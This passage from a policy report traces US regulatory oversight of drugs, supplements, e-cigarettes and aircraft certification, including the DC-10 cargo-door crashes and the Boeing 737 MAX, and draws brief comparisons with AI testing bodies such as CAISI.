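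But one of the missing drugs that critics cited was practolol, a heart drug that caused fewer breathing problems than the alternative sold in America. Its British maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. A drug available only abroad could therefore be a lost benefit or an avoided harm, and it could take years to learn which. Waiting can also do great harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

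### Approvals just before the deadline

The 1992 fee programme, which introduced review deadlines, was meant to reduce such delays. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the deadlines also made decisions worse. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. Among 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The rate was 5% among 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change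 them noticeably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records were also missing many.

In 2012, Carpenter and three other political scientists returned to the question with more years of data and more measures of harm. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these drugs had more problems afterwards. They suggested that reviewers under time pressure had less opportunity to settle warnings and plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors and accounting for other plausible explanations, they found that the link between deadlines and later problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

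The deadlines clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. The evidence that they made those decisions less safe is weaker, partly because difficult drugs may both take longest to review and cause the most trouble later. Pressure on the FDA's budget was enough to make its decisions cluster around the deadlines, even though it kept its full power to refuse drugs and no drug went on sale automatically when it missed a deadline.

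### What companies disclose about a refusal

For most of this period, the public could learn little about why the FDA had turned a drug down. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 confidential complete response letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. They divided the letters into 687 statements about deficiencies and looked for each one in the matching release.

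The press releases contained only 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. They included 16% of the statements about efficacy and 15% of those about safety, according to RAPS. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and 21% of the releases contained nothing that matched the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, but only 59% of the companies that received those letters mentioned the request, according to PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (2015).

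Some omissions were probably harmless, since a letter may list many small points and a press release is short. But a request for a new trial matters to investors, because approval could be years away, and to patients and doctors, because the existing evidence did not satisfy the regulator. Doshi (2015), in *The many problems of the research enterprise*, added that no company had published its letter. Companies had to answer every FDA objection in detail, but they disclosed far less when disclosure was voluntary.

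In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its complete response letters in a central database. The first batch of more than 200 covered only drugs that the agency later approved, and most of the letters were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. In September the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets removed.

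The policy soon met opposition. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reported a lawyer's argument that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violated the FDA's own regulations. The agency paused publication in April 2026 after a petition on behalf of an unnamed drug company, according to Fierce Biotech. It released another 14 letters on 10 July and said that it would continue. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the government planned to propose a rule in October to give the policy a firmer legal basis. A regulator with full power to refuse a product may therefore still need separate legal authority to publish its reasons.

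### The same companies after approval

Approval also creates a useful comparison, because afterwards a company may still owe the FDA studies but is already earning money from the drug.

Until 2007 the FDA often had to rely on companies' promises to complete this later research. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of that year let the agency require studies of serious safety risks after approval and fine companies that failed to carry them out. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, a 2017 paper by Steven Woloshin and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tracked 614 required or promised studies from 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth.

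Delays remain common. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (2025) examined 220 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2019. The agency required 137 studies in children for 62 of these drugs, and 65 of those studies (47%) fell behind schedule at some point. Efficacy and safety studies were delayed at similar rates. The law did not allow the FDA to withdraw a drug from adults merely because the company was late with a children's study, so the agency had lost its main leverage.

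Weaker leverage may not have caused all the delays. Trials in children are hard to recruit for, and once a drug is on sale, patients may not want to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo. Companies also miss their own schedules before approval, but a late study at that stage delays their revenue. After approval, it may instead postpone bad news about a product that is already selling.

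The problem is most serious for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate end point. This is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that probably predicts a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. More than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (2024).

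Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature birth, is an example of this weakness. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. The reform moves part of the obligation back to the period when the company still needs the FDA's consent, because a trial that has already enrolled patients is harder to postpone than one the company has only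 promised.

### Supplements and e-cigarettes

The FDA has much less power, either in law or in practice, over some other products it oversees. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without approval. If a supplement contains an ingredient that was not on the US market before the Act, the company must generally notify the FDA 75 days before sale and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe, but it does not need a reply. If the government wants to remove a supplement as unsafe, it has the burden of proof.

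This can work slowly, as it did with ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997 after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but critics attacked the evidence and the agency withdrew much of the proposal. The lack of studies helped ephedra's sellers, although it had kept thalidomide off the market. Metabolife, a leading seller, collected more than 14,000 records of health complaints from customers but did not hand them over until 2002. The FDA banned supplements containing ephedra's active compounds in 2004.

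Supplement companies also have little reason to run the large trials that drug companies run. They may claim that a product "supports" some function of the body without first proving it to the FDA. The difference is partly commercial, because a company that pays for a trial of a common herb cannot stop competitors from using the results. But drug companies made thousands of poorly supported claims before 1962 even though they could patent their products, so the lack of a legal requirement probably matters too.

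The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires companies to get the FDA's authorisation before selling a new tobacco product. The agency extended this rule to e-cigarettes in 2016, when they were already on sale across the country. It let them stay on the market while it postponed the deadline for applications, until a court set one for September 2020. Companies then applied for authorisation of millions of products, many of them minor variations in flavour or nicotine strength.

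The FDA rejected most of these applications, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that it had unfairly changed its standards. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products. Yet most of those on sale in American shops were unauthorised, and many were disposable devices imported from China. The law requires e-cigarettes to be approved before sale, as it does drugs. But pharmacists will not stock unapproved medicines and insurers will not pay for them, whereas thousands of small shops were willing to sell unapproved e-cigarettes.

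The rule had more effect on companies with a brand and American assets to protect. Juul Labs submitted a long scientific application, challenged the FDA's refusal in 2022 and won authorisation in July 2025. Many makers of disposable e-cigarettes never obtained permission, and could respond to a warning letter by selling a similar product under a new name.

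## Aircraft from 1926 to 2018: certification, delegation and the DC-10 agreement

Drug companies run their own trials, but government staff judge the results. In aviation, the manufacturer's employees also do much of the judging, on behalf of a regulator that keeps the final say.

Federal review of aircraft began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required the Commerce Department to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness and license pilots. Manufacturers largely supported the law because they hoped federal inspection would persuade the public to fly. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the work to a new Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967.

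### From application to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a new airliner with a type of battery that no airliner has carried. Certification will probably take three to five years. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the company begins by briefing the agency on the design and applying for a type certificate. The FAA assigns a project manager and assesses the risks early on.

The two sides then agree on the rules the design must meet, called the certification basis. Under *Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, these are normally the rules in force on the date of application, so the company doesn't have to keep redesigning the aircraft as the rules change. If the existing rules don't adequately cover the new battery, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires these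 to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The company can also propose another way to meet a rule's purpose.

Next, the company drafts certification plans, which state how it will prove that the design meets each rule. It may use tests, analysis, inspections or simulations, and the FAA decides whether the proposed method is sound and what result counts as a pass. For the battery, engineers might propose to overheat one cell and see whether the fire spreads. If the FAA thinks this test is too easy, it can object before the company has built an aircraft around the battery.

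The company then builds prototypes. In a conformity inspection, inspectors check that the aircraft or part matches its drawings, because a test of one that differs would prove little about the design. The company conducts its own test flights and corrects the problems it finds. When the FAA is ready to begin official flight tests, it issues a type inspection authorization.

Before granting the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the agreed rules, or that other features make up for any rule it does not meet. Under *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates*, it must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. This second requirement lets the FAA refuse a dangerous design even if the written rules do not cover the danger.

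A type certificate covers only the design. To mass-produce the airliner, the company also needs a production certificate, and the FAA examines its factory and quality controls before issuing one. A company without a production certificate may build aircraft for up to six months after it receives the type certificate, but it must present each aircraft for inspection. The FAA's *Production Under Type Certificate Only* warns that the agency's limited resources may delay these inspections.

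Under this process, the regulator and the company agree on what counts as proof while the design can still change. If the FAA examined only finished aircraft, the company would hear objections only after spending most of its money. Douglas had a similar problem with its MD-11 airliner. European authorities interpreted an identically worded rule differently from the FAA and decided that Douglas had not done enough to limit the damage from an exploding engine. Douglas officials said that several such differences cost the company $21 million, according to GAO's *Aircraft Certification*, a 1992 report by Congress's audit office.

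The FDA's meetings with drug companies before phase 3 serve a similar purpose, but the FAA's agreements cover every rule that applies to the aircraft. These agreements work badly if both sides overlook the same problem. The FAA wrote special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, but Boeing and the FAA still missed a critical safety test. In January 2013, after batteries had failed on two 787s, the FAA grounded the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later blamed insufficient FAA guidance and oversight, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*.

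### Who makes the findings

Certifying an airliner involves thousands of findings, and FAA staff make only a minority of them. Private individuals have examined and tested aircraft for the government since 1927, according to the FAA's history of the practice. The 1958 Act gave the agency broad authority to appoint them. Many of these "designees" are engineers employed by the manufacturer. When they check a calculation or watch a test for the FAA, they must apply the agency's rules rather than serve the company's interests.

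Each time the FAA expanded this delegation, it argued that designees would serve the public faster, reduce the government's costs and free its own staff for other safety work. Another reason was its staff's weaker technical competence. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) cites a 1980 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that the FAA's certification staff were far less competent than the industry's engineers. Such an agency may get better technical judgment from a company engineer than from its own staff, but it is also less able to tell when the company engineer is wrong.

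Congress was already worried about delegation in 1973. At a hearing that year, Representative Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The NTSB's chairman replied that the problems the board had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself.

By 1993 the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification activities. The GAO found that the FAA had not given its staff meaningful guidance on how to stay involved. The agency had also not filled all the posts in a programme of in-house experts it set up in 1979, or consulted those experts at key moments. *Is The FAA Up To The Job?*, a journalist's investigation, reported that Boeing employees had done the overwhelming majority of the work to certify the Boeing 777, while FAA staff did little more than audit safety tests at random.

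In 2004 the GAO put the delegated share of certification activities at 90%. It considered delegation a strength, because FAA staff could concentrate on new and complex designs, but it also found the agency's oversight inconsistent. A routine check counts as much towards the 90% as a decision about the flight controls, so the FAA could have a great deal of influence over a design or very little, depending on which 10% it kept.

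The FAA went further in 2005 with Organization Designation Authorization. It had delegated work to some companies since 1956, but had mostly appointed individual designees itself. Under the new scheme, it could authorize a manufacturer to run a unit that makes findings for the FAA, and the manufacturer chose and managed the unit's staff. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Program; establishment* maintained that designees performing a delegated function are "legally distinct from" their employers. Their careers still depended on those employers, and an engineer who delayed a new aircraft might now have to justify the delay to a company manager before the FAA heard about it.

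The FAA later planned to withdraw further from individual projects. Three unions representing its certification staff, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, objected in their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (February 2017). They said the plan would cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement in projects from about 40% to 15%. The unions had an interest in keeping the work, but they also represented the people who knew most about what the FAA would stop checking. The first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed in October 2018.

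Delegation did not remove the FAA's power to refuse a certificate. But the agency can't refuse a design over a flaw it doesn't know about, and under delegation the manufacturer's employees usually learn of flaws first.

### A cargo door that could look locked

McDonnell Douglas put its three-engined DC-10 into service in August 1971, in a race with Lockheed's similar TriStar. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970 and that the FAA ordered the company to correct the problem.

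The door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. An electric motor closed the four latches. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle, so that the vent door would stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurizing normally.

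On 12 June 1972, a worker in Detroit used his knee to force down the handle of the rear cargo door on American Airlines Flight 96. He noticed that the vent door was slightly crooked and told a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door blew off. The air in the hold escaped, and the pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor. The floor beams carried the control cables for the tail and the rear engine, and the collapse cut or jammed many of the cables. The crew landed without rudder control, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973).

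Tests at the manufacturer showed that about 120 pounds of force could push the handle into its locked position without the pins in place. The force bent parts of the mechanism, and the bending could also trip the switch that turned off the warning light. A single hard push could therefore defeat the handle, vent door and light, which had seemed to be separate protections.

McDonnell Douglas already knew that the latches were unreliable. On 30 May, after three airlines had reported latch motor failures, it had recommended thicker wiring in a service bulletin, a manufacturer's notice advising airlines to modify an aircraft. American Airlines had not yet made the change and had no legal duty to do so.

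On 6 July the NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA. The first was to require a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle and vent door unless the pins were fully engaged. The second was to require vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that losing a door would put less pressure on the floor. The vents would have helped even if the door was closed improperly in a way the lock didn't prevent.

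### The agreement

The FAA can make a repair compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, and its western regional office began preparing one for the DC-10. But the FAA's head, John Shaffer, spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the two agreed on a less drastic course, as Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts. The company would send out service bulletins and run its own campaign to modify the fleet. According to the FAA's own account, staff had already written an emergency directive, but the agency never released it.

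Shaffer answered the NTSB on 7 July, a day after its recommendations. He wrote that all the airlines flying this version of the DC-10 were checking the doors and would make the modifications described in two of the bulletins within 300 hours. He said complete venting might not be feasible, but that the FAA would consider it.

The Windsor aircraft had averaged about 6.7 flight hours a day since delivery, so 300 hours would take about six and a half weeks. But House subcommittee records showed that several DC-10s still lacked the modification eight months after the bulletin, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*. Shaffer maintained that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive. Many airlines did make the changes voluntarily, but the delays are evidence against his claim.

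The company never officially explained why it opposed a directive. Time suggested that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas were competing for a market that many people thought too small for three large airliners, and a compulsory order would have made a serious fault in the DC-10 known to every potential customer. An FAA official later admitted that members of Congress gently pressed the agency to speed up approvals, and that company engineers tried to impress its examiners with their expertise. These admissions don't prove that such pressure decided the matter in 1972.

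One bulletin, dated 3 July 1972, called for a support plate that would prevent anyone from forcing the handle. A DC-10 meant for Turkish Airlines was still on the assembly line, so McDonnell Douglas was supposed to fit the plate itself. Three inspectors signed records stating that the company had done so, but it had not. The division's president told Congress in 1974 that he could not explain why.

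On 3 March 1974, that aircraft took off from Paris for London with 346 people on board. The worker who had closed its rear cargo door noticed nothing unusual. The locking pins had not engaged, but a badly adjusted switch had turned off the warning light. The modified door had a small window for checking the pins, but nobody looked through it, and investigators found it too small to make the check easy. At about 11,000 feet, the door blew off and the floor collapsed. The floor carried a heavier load than at Windsor, and this time its collapse severed the cables the crew needed to control the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

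### Would a directive have prevented the crash?

The FAA considers it unclear whether a directive would have prevented the crash, because the aircraft's records falsely showed that the company had made the repair. An airline or inspector relying on those records would have believed the aircraft already complied. French investigators at the BEA concluded that corrective measures could have prevented the accident.

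Whether a directive in 1972 would have prevented the Paris crash depends largely on what it required. If it had only made the 1972 bulletins compulsory, the false record could still have hidden the missing work, although the FAA might have checked more closely. After the crash, the agency inspected the DC-10 fleet for compliance. A directive based on the NTSB's advice would have required a new locking mechanism and floor vents. Inspectors would have been less likely to miss the absence of these larger changes than that of one support plate. A stronger order would therefore probably have reduced the risk substantially, though it could not have guaranteed that the company did the work.

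Within four days of the crash, the FAA sent airlines a telegram ordering them to make the 1972 modifications before flying their DC-10s again. On 22 March the NTSB pointed out that this was the FAA's first compulsory action on the door, and that it still left a false lock physically possible. McDonnell Douglas had offered a redesigned mechanism that prevented false locks since October 1973, again through a service bulletin. The FAA ordered airlines to install it on 22 March, and *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) set a deadline of 1 July 1974. In 1975 a further directive required stronger or better-vented floors on the DC-10 and on large Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus aircraft.

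McDonnell Douglas had by then begun installing the new mechanism voluntarily, according to a news report in Press' *Order to modify* (1974). The company might therefore have finished the work without an order, as it might have in 1972. The order mattered because it set a legally binding deadline for every American DC-10 operator. It did not directly bind foreign airlines, so the FAA had to send it to their governments.

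Throughout this period, the FAA had the power to ground the DC-10. It finally used that power in June 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The agency hesitated for twelve days before suspending the aircraft's design certificate. The grounding affected 138 DC-10s in the United States and 132 abroad, and cost the airlines an estimated $5 million a day, according to Time. Costs on this scale may make a regulator hesitate to ground an aircraft already in service, even when it has clear legal power to do so.

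### Investigators who cannot give orders

The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot compel anyone to act. In 1972 it was still part of the Department of Transportation, like the FAA. A 1974 law made it independent so that it could criticize the department's agencies more freely. It can issue recommendations at any point in an investigation, and it tracks each recommendation until it closes it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

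Recipients respond acceptably to about four in five of these recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with little change in between. These figures cover all kinds of transport, not only aviation.

The NTSB calculates the acceptance rate by dividing the number of recommendations that have received an acceptable response by the number that have received either an acceptable or an unacceptable one. It leaves out recommendations that it has withdrawn, replaced or found no longer applicable, and those still awaiting a judgment. For example, if it issues 100 recommendations, of which 78 receive an acceptable response, 17 receive an unacceptable one and 5 become obsolete, the rate is 78 out of 95, or about 82%.

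"Acceptable" is a fairly generous category because it includes alternatives that the NTSB considers good enough and promising work that the recipient has not finished. The rate also does not reflect speed, so a recommendation that a regulator carries out only after a second crash can still count as accepted. In 1974 the NTSB said that only about half of the design changes it recommended became airworthiness directives. That figure comes closer to measuring how often the FAA compelled manufacturers to follow the board's advice, though it is from an earlier period and some companies may have made changes without a directive.

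Even so, the board gets much of what it asks for without the power to give orders, partly because of publicity. It publishes its findings and, as the GAO explained in 2020, uses a "Most Wanted List" to press for changes that others have been slow to make. A regulator that ignores a recommendation also knows that the public will be able to read the warning if the same thing happens again.

Federal law also requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation formally within 90 days, and to give reasons for refusing one. *NTSB Safety Recommendations*, from PHMSA, the agency that regulates pipelines and hazardous cargo, describes the same duty. The duty requires officials to reply but doesn't ensure that they act. Shaffer's prompt reply in 1972 would have satisfied it.

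The NTSB's evidence is also often hard to dispute. Its investigators recovered the Windsor door from a field and watched the mechanism fail in a test. An AI tester warning of a harm that has not yet happened will usually have less persuasive evidence. The NTSB can also send its advice to a regulator that can make it compulsory, whereas CAISI and UK AISI mostly have to persuade the developer.

The board's influence still depends on whether the regulator acts in time. The FAA tightened its door design rules after the Paris crash, but it did not review existing door systems on other airliners until 1989. In February of that year, a cargo door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 after take-off from Honolulu, and nine passengers were thrown out and lost at sea. A door had opened on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier. The NTSB concluded that Boeing and the FAA had again been too slow to correct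 the fault.

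## Aircraft from 2018 to 2026: the 737 MAX and what Boeing did after it

On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737-8, the first of the 737 MAX family. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737-8 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA could have refused the design and had certified versions of the 737 since the 1960s, but the officials who approved the 737-8 did not understand the software that pushed the plane's nose down in both crashes.

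### One sensor and a late change

The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A derivative is cheaper to certify than a new aircraft because many of its unchanged parts can stay under older rules. It is also cheaper for airlines if their 737 pilots need little extra training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training, so it had a financial reason to make the new aircraft seem like the old one.

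The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply upwards, the engines produced extra lift that made it rise more easily. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier models (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

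MCAS relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor failed and showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds later MCAS could push the nose down again. This happened repeatedly in both crashes. In its review of Boeing's later redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

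Boeing's original design for MCAS was much weaker. The software operated only at high speed, needed a second signal, high g-force, to activate, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Without the g-force condition, one faulty sensor was enough to activate the software.

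Boeing's engineers accepted a single sensor because they assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects could be, and a failure that could be catastrophic must not depend on a single part. Because of its assumption about pilots, Boeing gave this failure a milder rating, which allowed the single sensor. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the unwanted movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off in a real cockpit.

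### What the FAA was told

Boeing told the FAA about the early version of MCAS but did not properly explain the later one. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change, including the large increase in the software's power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA officials therefore approved the system without clearly understanding how it worked. They concentrated on parts of the aircraft they considered riskier, such as its engines and landing gear, according to Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

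The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Some of the information the FAA needed had therefore not reached the people judging whether the software was safe.

Boeing also had reasons to play down MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training, and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the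 following year, so how far individuals at Boeing intended to mislead the agency remains disputed.

Weaknesses at the FAA made the missing information more dangerous. In 2019 the agency asked a panel of experts from its staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticised both Boeing and the FAA. It found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. This, combined with the agency's limited involvement, left it unable to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify the system, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

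The inspector general's second report, published in February 2021, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established certification processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. This is more worrying than a finding that somebody broke the rules, because it means an unsafe design could pass through the normal procedure. One reason was that the process was inadequate for assessing new systems on older models, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

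### Boeing employees working for the FAA

Boeing employees made most of the compliance findings for the MAX, under the delegation scheme that the FAA had introduced in 2005. According to the inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing's designees, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50.

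Some of Boeing's designees saw the danger. In 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and House investigators found that the company did not pass such concerns on to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the designees who answered reported "undue pressure". The international panel also found signs of such pressure on designees who worked on the MAX.

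In September 2020 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee published its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report's main explanations for the disaster included production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment at Boeing and the conflict of interest built into delegation. The committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient".

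It is less certain that the FAA would have refused the design if its own engineers had done all the work. The international panel thought fully informed FAA staff would probably have asked harder questions about MCAS. But the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so a government engineer might well have accepted it too. The agency most clearly lacked the result of the 2012 simulator test and a full description of the 2016 change. With those, an FAA engineer could have seen that the assumption was wrong and that much more depended on it after the change.

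In 2017 the FAA had the power to stop the MAX, but it relied on Boeing to tell it what there was to examine. CAISI today examines AI models directly but cannot stop a release.

### Twenty months on the ground

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals on how to respond if the software malfunctioned. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the code. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged that the new instructions reduced the risk enough for the time being, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened before the new software was ready.

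China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, a day after the second crash, and most other countries followed. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March. As with the DC-10, it had been slow to stop flights of an aircraft already in service. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

The FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and switch off if they disagreed. The software could now act only once each time the angle became too steep, and pilots could always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid. Each change dealt with a weakness that Boeing or the FAA could have corrected before 2017.

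Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the review of the redesign, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, the company interfered with evidence about pilot reaction times, the same assumption that had already proved wrong, while the FAA was under as much scrutiny as it had ever been.

### What Congress changed

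The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. It left the FAA's power to refuse a design largely unchanged and focused on getting the agency better information.

Manufacturers of airliners must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. They must also report later changes to such systems, a requirement that would have covered the 2016 expansion of MCAS. This Act also created the rule that the FAA must usually check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates work on hazardous features.

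The Act also tries to protect the engineers who make findings for the FAA. Manufacturers used to choose these engineers, but the FAA must now approve each one individually and assign advisers they can consult. A supervisor who harasses or threatens them over their findings faces a civil penalty. In February 2024, however, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly over salaries and layoffs.

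The inspector general wrote in 2021 that "it is not clear" that the FAA's oversight could identify future safety problems inside Boeing's unit, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

The Act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its crew-alerting system ranked warnings by urgency and helped pilots decide what to do first. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner in production without such a system. Boeing had two more versions of the MAX awaiting approval, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, and could not meet the deadline. In July 2022 its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit.

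Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions of the MAX would be safer if the alerts worked the same way in all of them. Relatives of the crash victims replied that confusing alerts had made it harder for the crews to save the aircraft. Two days after the deadline passed, a new law exempted designs that the manufacturer had applied to certify before the 2020 Act. In return, Boeing had to add a better system for checking the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and to install both on MAX aircraft already in service.

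This compromise improved safety on more aircraft than the original rule would have covered. But it also showed that a manufacturer with enough customers and employees can persuade Congress to change a requirement the FAA cannot waive.

### Whether Boeing behaved differently

The FAA had approved a flight-control system on the MAX that it did not understand, but it was much stricter with the 777X, a new version of Boeing's large 777. Boeing needed a type inspection authorization to begin the 777X's official flight tests. The FAA refused to grant one in a letter of 13 May 2021, which the *Seattle Times* later published. It said that Boeing had not supplied enough safety data, that an important avionics system was not mature, and that the company had to explain why the nose had moved without a command from the pilots on a test flight in December 2020.

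The FAA let the tests begin in July 2024, more than three years after the letter. The following month, Boeing found that a part connecting the engine to the wing had failed on one of its test aircraft, and it stopped test flights until January 2025. Boeing found the failure before the 777X had carried any passengers. Under its original schedule, it would have been delivering the aircraft since 2020. Boeing was inspecting its own aircraft, so it might have found the broken part even under a lenient regulator.

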